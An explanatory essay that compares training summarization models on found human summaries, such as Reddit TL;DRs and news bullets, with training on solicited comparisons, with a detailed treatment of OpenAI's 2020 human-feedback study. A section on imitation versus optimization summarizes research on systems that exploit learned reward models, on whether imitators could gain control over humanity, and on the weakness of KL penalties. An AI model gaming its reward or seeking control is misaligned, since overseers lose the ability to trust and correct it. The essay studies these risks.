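# Learning values from existing human summaries or from solicited comparisons

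## Found summaries, solicited comparisons and how models learn from them

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main points. Current systems are mostly language models, neural networks that write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and they learn to summarize largely from human data. Some of that data consists of summaries that people had already written for their own readers, such as the line a Reddit user adds to a long post, the bullet points beside a news story, or the abstract of a scientific paper. Other data consists of judgments that researchers asked for, in which a person reads two summaries of the same text and picks the better one. Both kinds exist for some texts, which makes summarization a good place to study whether trainers teaching a model what is important should rely on what people wrote unprompted or on what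 they choose when asked.

### Why a summary involves values

In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) wrote that translation should lose nothing, while summarization deliberately drops most of the text, aiming to preserve the key concepts. The text alone does not determine which concepts are key, so somebody has to decide.

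Asking people to summarize what is important does little to settle what they will include. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which workers summarized what they considered most important in 100 news articles and highlighted the sentences they had drawn on. Five workers read each article, which had about 16.6 sentences on average. At least one worker highlighted 5.4 of those sentences on average, at least three agreed on 0.627, and all five agreed on 0.028, or roughly one sentence in every 36 articles. The workers' summaries did identify the main topics, so they disagreed about the rest rather than being careless. When the summary instead had to answer three given questions, the average number of sentences with at least three votes rose to 1.392, so telling workers what the summary was for more than doubled agreement by this measure but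 still left much open.

That fits an older analysis in *Automatic summarising*, which divides a summary's purpose into situation, audience and use. The paper notes that people who build summarizers often state none of these, perhaps because they think the purpose is obvious.

Wording matters as well as selection, because an accurate summary can still take a side. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of a BBC story. A person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages sold in South Africa, while a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Both can be compatible with the facts, but only the model's wording suggests how to feel about them. Human writers do this too. Pastorino and Moosavi estimate that about 53% of the human summaries of political news, and 31% of those on health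 and science, promote some interpretation of the event. These percentages are rough because three language models did the labeling, and the correction for their errors relies on 320 expert labels, all for model-written summaries.

### Where the human data comes from

A *found summary* is a short version of a text that someone wrote for their own readers and that researchers later collected as training data. It is called a *reference summary* when a dataset treats it as the correct answer for that text.

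The Reddit data comes from *TL;DR* (Völske, Potthast and colleagues, 2017). Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short version, as a courtesy to readers. Völske and colleagues searched posts and comments from 2006 to 2016 for this marker, split each one at the marker, and obtained about 4 million pairs of a text and its summary, both written by the same person. They also noticed that some TL;DRs are questions or verdicts rather than summaries.

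The CNN/DailyMail dataset began as a reading test for machines. Both news sites print bullet points with their articles. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) blanked out one name at a time in those bullets, and a machine had to recover it from the article. Nallapati and colleagues then joined the bullets in their original order and used the result as the article's summary, which gave them 286,817 training pairs.

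Narayan, Cohen and Lapata introduced XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). They took 226,711 BBC articles and used the opening sentence of each, written by a professional, typically the article's author, as the summary of the rest of the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes these sentences as prefaces. Someone who reads a preface can go on to read the article.

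Headlines are a cruder source of summaries. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2015) paired the headline of each article in Gigaword, a large newswire archive, with the article's first sentence. Narayan and colleagues distinguished their one-line summaries from headlines, which are written to get people to read the story.

Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*, gathered about 215,000 scientific papers from the preprint repository arXiv and 133,000 from the medical repository PubMed. They used the papers' author-written abstracts as "ground truth summaries" because the papers already came with them.

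None of these writers was working for a machine-learning team. A *commissioned summary*, by contrast, is one that a person writes on request and to instructions. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) commissioned summaries for *SQuALITY* because a collector of found summaries has to accept whatever subjects they cover. They hired 18 freelancers and undergraduates to read science-fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words and summarize them from scratch, at about $6 a summary, and told them that the summaries would be used in AI development.

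Commissioned writers still bring their own habits. The people who summarized Norwegian news for *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) used different strategies, but all reported following journalistic priorities, and they found it hard to shorten long opinion pieces without turning opinions into facts. Found and commissioned summaries are both "human-written", but they are different enough that a result about found summaries may not hold for commissioned ones.

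A *solicited comparison* is a judgment, made on request, about which of two outputs is better. The main example throughout is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study that collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Hourly paid *labelers* made the comparisons. A labeler first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The *rubric*, a set of written instructions, described a good summary under six headings: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labelers were to give more weight to the headings nearer the top. They had no formula for trading one heading against another and were to learn how to do so through practice and feedback.

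### Norms, values and biases

Each of these sources reflects some *norm*, a standard for what a good summary keeps, drops and sounds like. A *value* is what the norm serves, such as saving the reader time, being candid about weak evidence or getting a laugh. The same norm can serve different values. Brevity, for example, may help a hurried reader or an editor who is short of space, so learning to be brief does not by itself teach a model which purpose brevity serves.

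The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines *bias* as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, according to a review of his book *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A coin, for example, is biased relative to the standard that fair coins set. People often use the word more loosely, for any slant they dislike. A single odd summary in the training data is not a bias in Kelly's sense, because it isn't systematic. The relevant standard for training data is the one the trainer intended, so the same habit can be a bias for one trainer and not for another. If Reddit users regularly exaggerate in their TL;DRs, that is a bias for someone who wants sober summaries, but someone building a convincing imitation of Reddit would want to keep it.

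Omissions in summaries are a bias when they consistently depart in the same direction from a standard that someone can state, as when summaries of studies keep leaving out limitations that the reader needs. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, treats selective omission itself as a form of bias, which is too broad because every summary omits selectively.

### One post, three summaries

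Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who is going on a date at the beach and wants tips. With it they print his own TL;DR and summaries by two models, each with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). One model had learned to imitate TL;DRs, and the other had started from such imitation and then learned from labelers' comparisons.

| In the post | The author's TL;DR | Imitation model | Feedback model |
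|---|---|---|---|
| His first date ever | "First date after 3 years in a relationship" | Only "a date" | "my first ever date" |
| A girlfriend for three years, but no actual dating | Half kept, as above | Dropped | Dropped |
| He met the girl at a festival a few days ago | Dropped | "a girl I met a few days ago" | Dropped |
| The date is tomorrow, and they will cycle there | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
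| "really nervous and excited", later "a bit scared" | "terrified" | Dropped | "a bit nervous and excited" |
| What should he bring, and what should they do? | Kept | Kept | Kept, with a "Thanks!" |

The author exaggerates in his TL;DR. In the post he writes that he is "a bit scared" and also excited, but in the TL;DR he leaves out the excitement and calls himself "terrified". His phrase "First date after 3 years in a relationship" is also misleading, because it suggests that he is newly single, when the post describes someone who has never been on a date. A stranger who read only the TL;DR might well give him advice that doesn't fit his situation. But only he knows how he felt, and "terrified" conveys in one word that this isn't a routine question about beach bags. Whether the word is an error depends on whether the summary should report the post or express its author's feelings.

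The imitation model's summary contains nothing false, but it is the blandest of the three. It leaves out both the nerves and the fact that this is a first date, leaving a question almost anyone could have asked. Although the model was trained on over a hundred thousand TL;DRs, it did not reproduce this author's drama.

The feedback model's summary is the most complete and the longest, at 28 words against 25 for the imitation model's and 21 for the author's. It gets the first date right and keeps the bicycles, but it omits the girl and weakens "really nervous" and "a bit scared" to "a bit nervous". A labeler following the rubric could reasonably prefer it for essence and accuracy, and could arguably count even the closing "Thanks!" in its favor on style.

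Stiennon and colleagues chose this post because it was short, so it is not evidence of how often models or authors behave this way. It does show how many small decisions fit into 28 words. The training methods differ in how models learn to make those decisions.

### Learning by imitation

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given example texts. The model already assigns a probability to every possible next token. Trainers show it a post *x* and the reference summary *y*, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of each token of the reference, given the post and the tokens before it. The quantity they minimize is

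loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's probability and the sum runs over the tokens of the summary. Making this small is the same as making the log-probability of the whole reference large.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference. Suppose the model gives a probability of 10% to "terrified", the word the author used at one point in the beach summary. If the word is treated as one token, the loss there is −log 0.1, about 2.3, whether the remaining 90% is on "scared" and "frightened" or on "engaged" and "divorced". Stiennon and colleagues' first complaint about the method is that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. They add that it pushes the model to put probability on every reference in the data, including the bad ones.

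The complaint is correct for a single example but needs qualifying when there are many thousands. Other authors in similar situations did write "scared", and few of them wrote "divorced" about a relationship that had not ended. If the references are faithful, meaning that the text supports everything in them, a model that matched their distribution perfectly would rarely invent anything. The loss fails to distinguish between kinds of error only where the model falls short of a perfect match, which in practice it always does. If the references are not faithful, better imitation makes things worse, because the model learns to add unsupported material. How much harm the method does therefore depends heavily on the summaries it imitates.

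### Learning from comparisons

A comparison contains no model answer to copy. It records only that, for one post, a person preferred one summary to another. Stiennon and colleagues first turned such records into a *reward model*, a network that gives any summary a numerical score. They took a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, attached a new output layer that produces a single number *r*, and trained it on the comparisons with the loss

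loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result of σ is the model's predicted probability that a labeler will choose the first summary. Equal scores give σ(0) = 50%. A gap of 0.5 gives

σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) = 1/(1 + 0.607) ≈ 0.62

so the reward model expects the higher-scoring summary to win about 62% of the time. If it does win, the loss is 0.47. If it loses, the loss is 0.97, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. A gap of 2 would mean 88%.

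Before training, Stiennon and colleagues discarded TL;DRs shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48, along with some profane ones and some that began with words like "Edit". The reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average. The researchers describe this as being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred, meaning odds of roughly 1.6 to 1, or 62 to 38.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a high score does not mean that a summary is good in any absolute sense. (Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the reference summaries to 0.) The loss also leaves out the labelers' reasons. One post in the study came from a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first of two candidate summaries stated that she had doubts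 about trying on dresses at all, which she had not quite written. The second was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. A reward model fitted only to those seven votes would score the inaccurate summary higher by log(4/3), about 0.29, and that difference does not record the labelers' disagreement about accuracy and coverage.

The last step is to train a *policy*, the model that writes the summaries, to get high scores. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this a million times. Because this step needs no reference summaries, it could use 287,790 posts,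 while imitation could use only the 123,169 whose TL;DRs had passed the filters.

The feedback model in the beach example learned first by imitating found summaries and then from comparisons. The study therefore measures the effect of adding comparisons to imitation.

### The trouble with win rates

To measure whether the added training helped, researchers usually use the *win rate*, the share of pairs in which a judge prefers a model's output to a fixed alternative, most often the reference summary. Labelers preferred the feedback models' summaries to the authors' own TL;DRs more than half the time.

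But a win rate is itself calculated from solicited comparisons. The researchers recruited and trained the labelers who judged the summaries, and the same standard for a good summary shaped both the training data and the test. Stiennon and colleagues state that their goal was summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they trained labelers to agree with those judgments. Any taste that labelers share will pass into the reward model and then into the policy, which will win more often when labelers judge the results. A model that imitates TL;DRs lacks this advantage because it learned from summaries written for other readers, who do not judge the results.

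Length is one example of this circularity. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models adapted by writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 70% to 65%. Most of the advantage remained, which is evidence in the method's favor. But the correction was possible only because length is easy to measure and someone thought to measure it. A shared liking for a calm tone or tidy endings would also inflate the win rate, by an unknown amount.

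Thousands of hours of labelers' time went into the feedback models, while the imitation models trained on text that Reddit users had written for free. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained to imitate summaries commissioned with the same money. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say it was too expensive. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of a high win rate comes from using comparisons and how much comes from paying careful people to apply a chosen standard.

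Win rates are still useful despite this circularity. If the trainer wants exactly what the labelers want, win rates measure the right thing. OpenAI similarly says that the method optimizes for a desired behavior once someone has defined it, but does not determine what that behavior should be. Evaluations would be less circular if they used judges who had no part in the training data, or asked questions whose answers don't depend on taste, such as whether the post supports each statement in the summary.

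Before win rates became common, researchers mostly scored summarizers with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. This favors models trained to imitate found summaries. Kryściński and colleagues point out that ROUGE requires exact matches, so it gives no credit for a good paraphrase. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a feedback model. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to a failure of ROUGE, which is a crude measure. But part of the gap could also arise because labelers and Reddit authors want different things from a summary, and the agreement rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

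## The case for learning from summaries people already wrote

If labelers and Reddit authors do want different things from a summary, a trainer has to decide whose wishes the model should follow. No single writer makes the full case for following the Reddit authors, so this section reconstructs it from the arguments of three groups. Dataset builders have given practical reasons for collecting existing summaries. Robotics researchers have argued that the traces of people's past behavior are evidence of what they want. Some AI safety researchers have argued that imitating humans is less dangerous than maximizing a score. Applying the arguments about robots and catastrophes to summaries is part of the reconstruction.

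### The argument from practice

Writers of found summaries have something at stake. The young man who asked Reddit about his beach date wanted strangers to read his post and answer it, and a bad TL;DR could have left him without advice. He also knew how frightened he was, which no labeler could know. A labeler who picks the worse of two summaries loses nothing comparable. Even commissioned writers have a different stake. Wang and colleagues paid their freelancers a bonus of $2.50 when fellow writers ranked a summary first of four, and $0.50 when it came last. The freelancers had a reason to please graders who had already read the story, but no reader depended on the summary.

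A found summary also shows what a person chose to write, while a comparison gives an opinion of what somebody else wrote. These two kinds of evidence can conflict. In the Reddit data that Völske and colleagues collected, the median TL;DR on a top-level post has 22 words, for a post of 269. The win rates showed that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries. The labelers may have been sincere, but OpenAI paid them to read, unlike Reddit's readers.

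Existing summaries are also plentiful. The 4 million Reddit pairs outnumber Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons by about 62 to 1 and come from 32,778 communities. People who write about personal finance and people who write about video games presumably differ in what they think is worth repeating. A corpus this broad can reflect both views, whereas one small pool of labelers might apply a single taste to everything.

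Finally, no laboratory told these writers what a good summary is, and they wrote before there was a rubric to follow. If all of this holds, a trainer who wants a model to keep what people care about should have it imitate existing summaries and use comparisons at most to fix particular faults.

### What the dataset builders wanted

Völske and colleagues had the humbler aim of collecting training data for neural summarizers. They found only two existing English collections that were large enough, both of them news. Reddit offered a different genre, informal and often badly written. They also valued having each text and its summary written by the same person. They removed known bot accounts because some Reddit users ran bots that produced TL;DRs automatically.

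The researchers did not argue that TL;DRs embody better values than other summaries, and their own checks gave mixed evidence on whether TL;DRs record how people summarize. They judged 95% of 1,000 random pairs to be correct. But as a rough test for true summaries, they also kept only pairs in which the post and the TL;DR shared a noun phrase, which left 966,430 pairs, or 24%. The true share could be higher, since a good paraphrase can fail the test. They also separated out 299,145 vulgar summaries, remarking that a model should rarely add vulgarity of its own. So although they were enthusiastic about found data, they had views on which parts of it a model should copy.

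Found data has practical drawbacks too. Wang and colleagues point out that such data often belongs to someone, and that many organizations will not host CNN/DailyMail for that reason. Raters without specialist training also cannot reliably judge what a model has learned from technical summaries, such as scientific abstracts.

### Reading preferences from what people leave behind

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes a more ambitious argument, based on the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, a household robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and its owner, Alice, forgets to tell it not to break the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is intact, so the robot can infer that she probably cares about it.

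The algorithm makes this inference by considering possible pasts. It describes Alice's preferences by a set of weights θ on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she usually takes clearly better actions and chooses almost at random between nearly equal ones. The probability of the room's present state s₀ is then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of past states and actions τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, allowing for a prior guess about them. Suppose, to take an invented case, that Alice crossed the room three times and each time had two equally short routes, one of them through the vase. If she did not care, the vase would survive with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8. If she cared a great deal, it would almost certainly survive. The intact vase is therefore about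 eight times as probable if she cares.

Shah and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot avoided the vase, and in another room it picked apples without being told to, because two apples were already in a basket. But when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it, because her leaving it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. In the original room, the algorithm gave carpets a small positive value only because Alice's likely routes crossed them. In a third test, Alice had used a battery to keep a toy train running, and the algorithm inferred both that she liked the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence could barely distinguish the two explanations. The first two errors went away when the algorithm no longer assumed a particular starting point for Alice.

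For summaries, the post corresponds to the room and the TL;DR to what the author left intact. The evidence is in one respect better than in the gridworlds, because the author had seen every detail of the post and could easily have kept any of them. Leaving out a detail is therefore more like walking around a vase than like never having been near one. But some features of a TL;DR are like the carpet. An author may open every TL;DR with "So" out of habit, and a model trained on summaries by thousands of such authors cannot distinguish that habit from a preference for the word.

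Supervised fine-tuning also skips a step in the argument that is supposed to support it. Shah and colleagues' robot looks at the state of the room and infers what Alice must have wanted, given what she could have done, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the author wrote. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) give an example where the difference matters: Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like it to be, and a robot that imitated the room would make more mess. They insist on separating what a person chose from what the person could not control. They also extended the method beyond gridworlds, using learned models to simulate backward from the present, and in some cases reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single observed state. Inferring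 what people wanted from their TL;DRs in this way would require some account of the time and effort each author could spare, which the Reddit data does not contain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places this kind of inference within a general model of human choice that also covers other forms of feedback.

### Values taken from documents

Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, apply a related idea to language models. They argue that preference data is expensive, that models trained on it can overfit to the majority's preferences, and that organizations mostly keep their values in ordinary documents. They split IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into passages, and had a large model write questions and answers about each one. For a second dataset, the model wrote two answers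 to each question, one faithful to the passage and one contradicting it. They then trained a smaller chat model to imitate the first set of answers, and afterwards to favor the faithful answer in each pair.

On the IBM guidelines, a judge model gave the imitation-trained model an average win rate of 60.3% against the other versions, and 61.5% after training on the pairs. On the human rights declaration, the win rate went from 64.9% to 64.0%, so the pairs added almost nothing. A baseline that only continued training on the raw text scored 52.4% and 49.7%, but it was given a retrieved passage when answering, and the best models were not. The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because Padhi and colleagues' models fell to about 39% on the IBM guidelines, below the baseline, when they were also given a retrieved passage. The new method still scored higher on overlap with reference answers,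 but those answers came from the same machine-written data.

The study gives some support to the claim that text can substitute for human labelers. It doesn't support the claim that practice is a better guide than stated opinion, because neither document records practice. IBM's guidelines describe how the company wants its employees to behave, so they are much closer to a labeler's rubric than to TL;DRs. Padhi and colleagues regard their method as a baseline that human preference data could later improve.

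### Imitating people or maximizing a score

Another argument for existing summaries is that a model can learn from them by imitation. Imitation rewards a model only for resembling the people it copies, so the model doesn't gain from flaws in a reward model as a policy trained against one does. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, subjectively rates the risk that a system will exploit its helper models as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward and low to medium for imitation. It also notes that imitation is limited to around human performance.

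Paul Christiano, later a co-author of Stiennon and colleagues' study, gives the case for and against imitation in *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. He considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. His main objection is that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually can't imitate a person exactly, and the closest imitation it can manage may be a bad one.

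His example is a person who stacks blocks successfully in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as the person does, but it takes 10 seconds to stack them. If the robot always knocks them over, it matches the person 5% of the time, whereas if it always stacks them, it never matches, because the person never stacks that slowly. By this measure the best imitation is to fail every time, although anyone would prefer slow success.

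A weak summarizer could be in the robot's position. It may be unable to compress a long quarrel into one exact sentence, as a good writer can, but able to produce the vague or flippant TL;DRs that are also in the data. Supervised fine-tuning would not teach it to fail every time, because the loss also penalizes it for giving the good summaries a low probability. Still, as Christiano says, the result depends on how a system approximates a target it cannot reach. The objection is much weaker for two-line summaries now that models have improved, but a model still cannot reproduce what the post's author knew and did not write in the post.

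Christiano concluded that falling back on maximization was sensible, but he also tried to fix imitation. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person performs the task while trying to look like the machine, the machine tries to look like the person, and an evaluator guesses which is which. The person ends up demonstrating a method that the machine can copy, and nobody optimizes for results in the world. The demonstrator has to adapt to the learner, which someone who wrote a TL;DR in 2012 cannot do, so the proposal would work with commissioned summaries but not existing ones. His answer to the worry about human-level limits also needs commissioned summaries. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he suggests that demonstrators could use AI help to exceed ordinary human performance, though he grants that the form of imitation he discusses there reproduces an expert's measurable quirks. In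 *How common is imitation?*, he worries more generally that imitation may stop working as tasks get harder, and that developers will then replace or supplement it.

Others disagree about whether imitation is safe even when it works. David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a system trained to copy human decisions may develop its own planning process, because planning is part of how people make decisions. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. The point about control is weaker than it sounds, because no human has had the opportunity to gain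 it, so we cannot tell from the data what people would do with that opportunity.

Even if pure imitation is safe, adding a little optimization may not be. The usual safeguard, which Stiennon and colleagues used, is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, known as a *KL penalty*. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty is not reliable for an advanced system when the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, which weighs many hypotheses about how the person behaves. They say that the systems of the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way, though a fine-tuning experiment suggested that the result was relevant in practice. This favors imitation alone over imitation followed by optimization. For summaries, though, the danger is a misleading or manipulative paragraph rather than extinction,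 and an imitator can produce such a paragraph if the people it imitates did.

### Preference, haste and house style

The argument from practice assumes that people choose what to put in a summary, but much of what people write is careless. Völske and colleagues' rules allowed TL;DRs of a single word. Some of these are presumably jokes and others were written by people who just wanted to be done, but the data has no labels to distinguish them. The man who wrote the beach post left out the festival where he met the girl, perhaps because he thought it was irrelevant or perhaps because he was typing on his phone.

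Having many summaries helps only if the people who wrote them were careless in different ways. If one hurried writer omits the location and another omits the date, a model trained on both can still learn that people usually include such details. But if most writers hurry, the typical summary is a hurried one, and with more data the model learns to imitate it more consistently. Still, someone with ten seconds to spare will probably write the most important thing first, so existing summaries may be better evidence of what people put first than of how much a summary should contain.

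House style raises a different problem, since a journalist who follows it is recording an employer's preference. All 226,711 summaries in XSum came from the BBC, and they are not independent judgments of importance if a few editors decided in advance most of what counts as important. Reddit summaries are much more varied, but the researchers' preferences still affect which ones are kept for training. Stiennon and colleagues trained their imitation models only on TL;DRs that had passed their own filters, about 3% of the number in Völske and colleagues' collection.

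Even when the data shows a person's preference clearly, that person may not defend it. An editor who writes teasing headlines may be annoyed by other people's. A model trained to copy the editor's headlines would learn to tease, while one trained on the editor's judgments of other people's headlines might learn not to.

### The readers' share in found text

Practice and judgment are also harder to separate than the argument assumes, because readers judge existing text before a researcher collects it. The TL;DR began as a reader's complaint about long posts, and authors then started adding summaries to preempt it, which Völske and colleagues call "anticipatory obedience". Reddit's members also vote on posts, and an author who has seen other people's posts voted down can learn what readers will tolerate. Editors select headlines, sometimes to attract clicks, and peer reviewers can demand changes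 to an abstract.

How much of this judgment a dataset captures depends on how its builders collected it. Völske and colleagues did not filter by votes, so a TL;DR that everybody ignored counts as much as one that thousands of people liked. Readers' opinions affect their data mainly through what authors had already learned to write. Weighting the pairs by votes would not fully solve the problem, because people vote on the whole post, and a funny story with a useless summary can still get many votes. It would also mean learning from people's judgments, although unsolicited ones.

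Some of this selection supports the case for found summaries, since Reddit's voters far outnumber any team of labelers and respond as actual readers. But voters often reward whatever gets their attention, and readers click on a headline before they can know whether it is accurate. This kind of selection weakens the safety argument in particular. A model that imitates headlines written by editors who pursued clicks will learn the techniques that worked for them, even though the model does not itself pursue clicks.

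## The case for asking people which summary is better

An existing summary may reflect its writer's haste, an editor's house style and whatever earned clicks. The alternative is to have somebody read the text and say which of two summaries summarizes it better. When OpenAI announced Stiennon and colleagues' study, it wrote that "usually, we don't want our models to imitate humans". It wanted high-quality answers, and people's writing often falls short of that.

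### What a judgment can teach that an example cannot

Many people who could not write a good summary of a court ruling can tell which of two summaries is better. If judging is generally easier than writing, trainers can buy more judgments than summaries for the same money. The model may also learn to write better summaries than the judges could, because they only need to recognize the better one.

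Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, measured how much time comparisons save. Their labelers wrote summaries of passages from novels and also compared model-written summaries. Excluding reading time, comparing two summaries took about half as long as writing one. With reading time included, comparisons were only about 40% faster, because labelers have to read the passage either way. When several comparisons shared one reading, they were nearly three times as fast. The saving therefore depends on how much labelers have to read. Having people read entire books would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point as working passage by passage, whether they wrote summaries or judged them.

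Comparisons also let people show how much an error matters. A labeler choosing between a summary that says "scared" instead of "terrified" and one that invents a divorce will usually reject the one with the divorce. From many such choices, a reward model can learn to score inventions well below changes of wording. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward model was sensitive to small but important differences. They asked labelers to improve existing summaries with minimal edits, then asked other people to choose between the two versions. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes few words but much of the meaning, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The model was less reliable when an improvement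 made the summary shorter. It scored those edits higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred them 76.4% of the time.

Another reason to prefer judgments is that labelers can vote against bad examples. By the counts in Stiennon and colleagues' appendix, roughly 44% of the comparisons included the post author's own TL;DR, so labelers often had the chance to mark down a careless one.

Labelers can also catch errors that the model introduces itself. During imitation training, the model predicts each word of a TL;DR from the words the author wrote before it. When it writes a summary on its own, it continues from its own words, and one odd phrase may leave it in a situation that no training example covered. Labelers can penalize the resulting errors when they compare its finished summaries.

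This assumes that labelers notice what is wrong with a summary and care about the same things as the trainer. If they don't, the model learns the labelers' faults instead of the summary writers'. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the trained models were worse as a result.

### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the labelers. They hired about 80 contractors, gave them paid training, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

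After the imitation stage, the researchers collected the 64,832 comparisons in batches. These included summaries by the posts' authors, the imitation models and earlier feedback models, and each new reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The policy's full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the policy's probability of writing that summary, and π₀ is the probability that the imitation model gave it. The second term is the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to keep some variety in its output and to stay close to the kinds of summaries that the reward model has seen. In the main runs β was 0.05, so a summary that the policy had made 100 times as likely cost it 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23. A score advantage of 0.23 corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons instead of half. The penalty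 thus allowed quite large changes in exchange for modest predicted gains.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written TL;DRs in 61% of pairs, but they preferred those of an imitation model ten times its size in only 43%. A perfect imitator would win about half the time, because labelers couldn't tell its summaries from the human ones. An imitation model can do somewhat better than that if it always picks the most probable next word, since this avoids some individual writers' lapses, but its training is meant only to match the TL;DRs. The feedback models surpassed them, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one did better than the smaller one.

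To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. They used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The figure of about 65% for the larger feedback model comes from this estimate. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

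Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the imitation models on all four, especially coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% of the imitation model's and 23% of the posters' own summaries. Across models, coverage was closely correlated with the overall score, so much of what the feedback models learned from the comparisons was to fit more of the post into the space allowed. A labeler who has just read the post will notice omissions that the poster, wanting quick advice, may have been content to make.

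The improvement doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning. The researchers also had an imitation model write many summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, a method called best-of-N. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average score, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality. This suggests that the gain came from the reward model's scores, and so from the comparisons used to train it. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

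Stiennon and colleagues then tried the Reddit-trained models on CNN/DailyMail articles without further training. Labelers rated the results on the same seven-point scale.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Average overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback model trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
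| Imitation model trained on the news sites' bullet points, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| The news sites' own bullet points | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model fine-tuned on the bullet points | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

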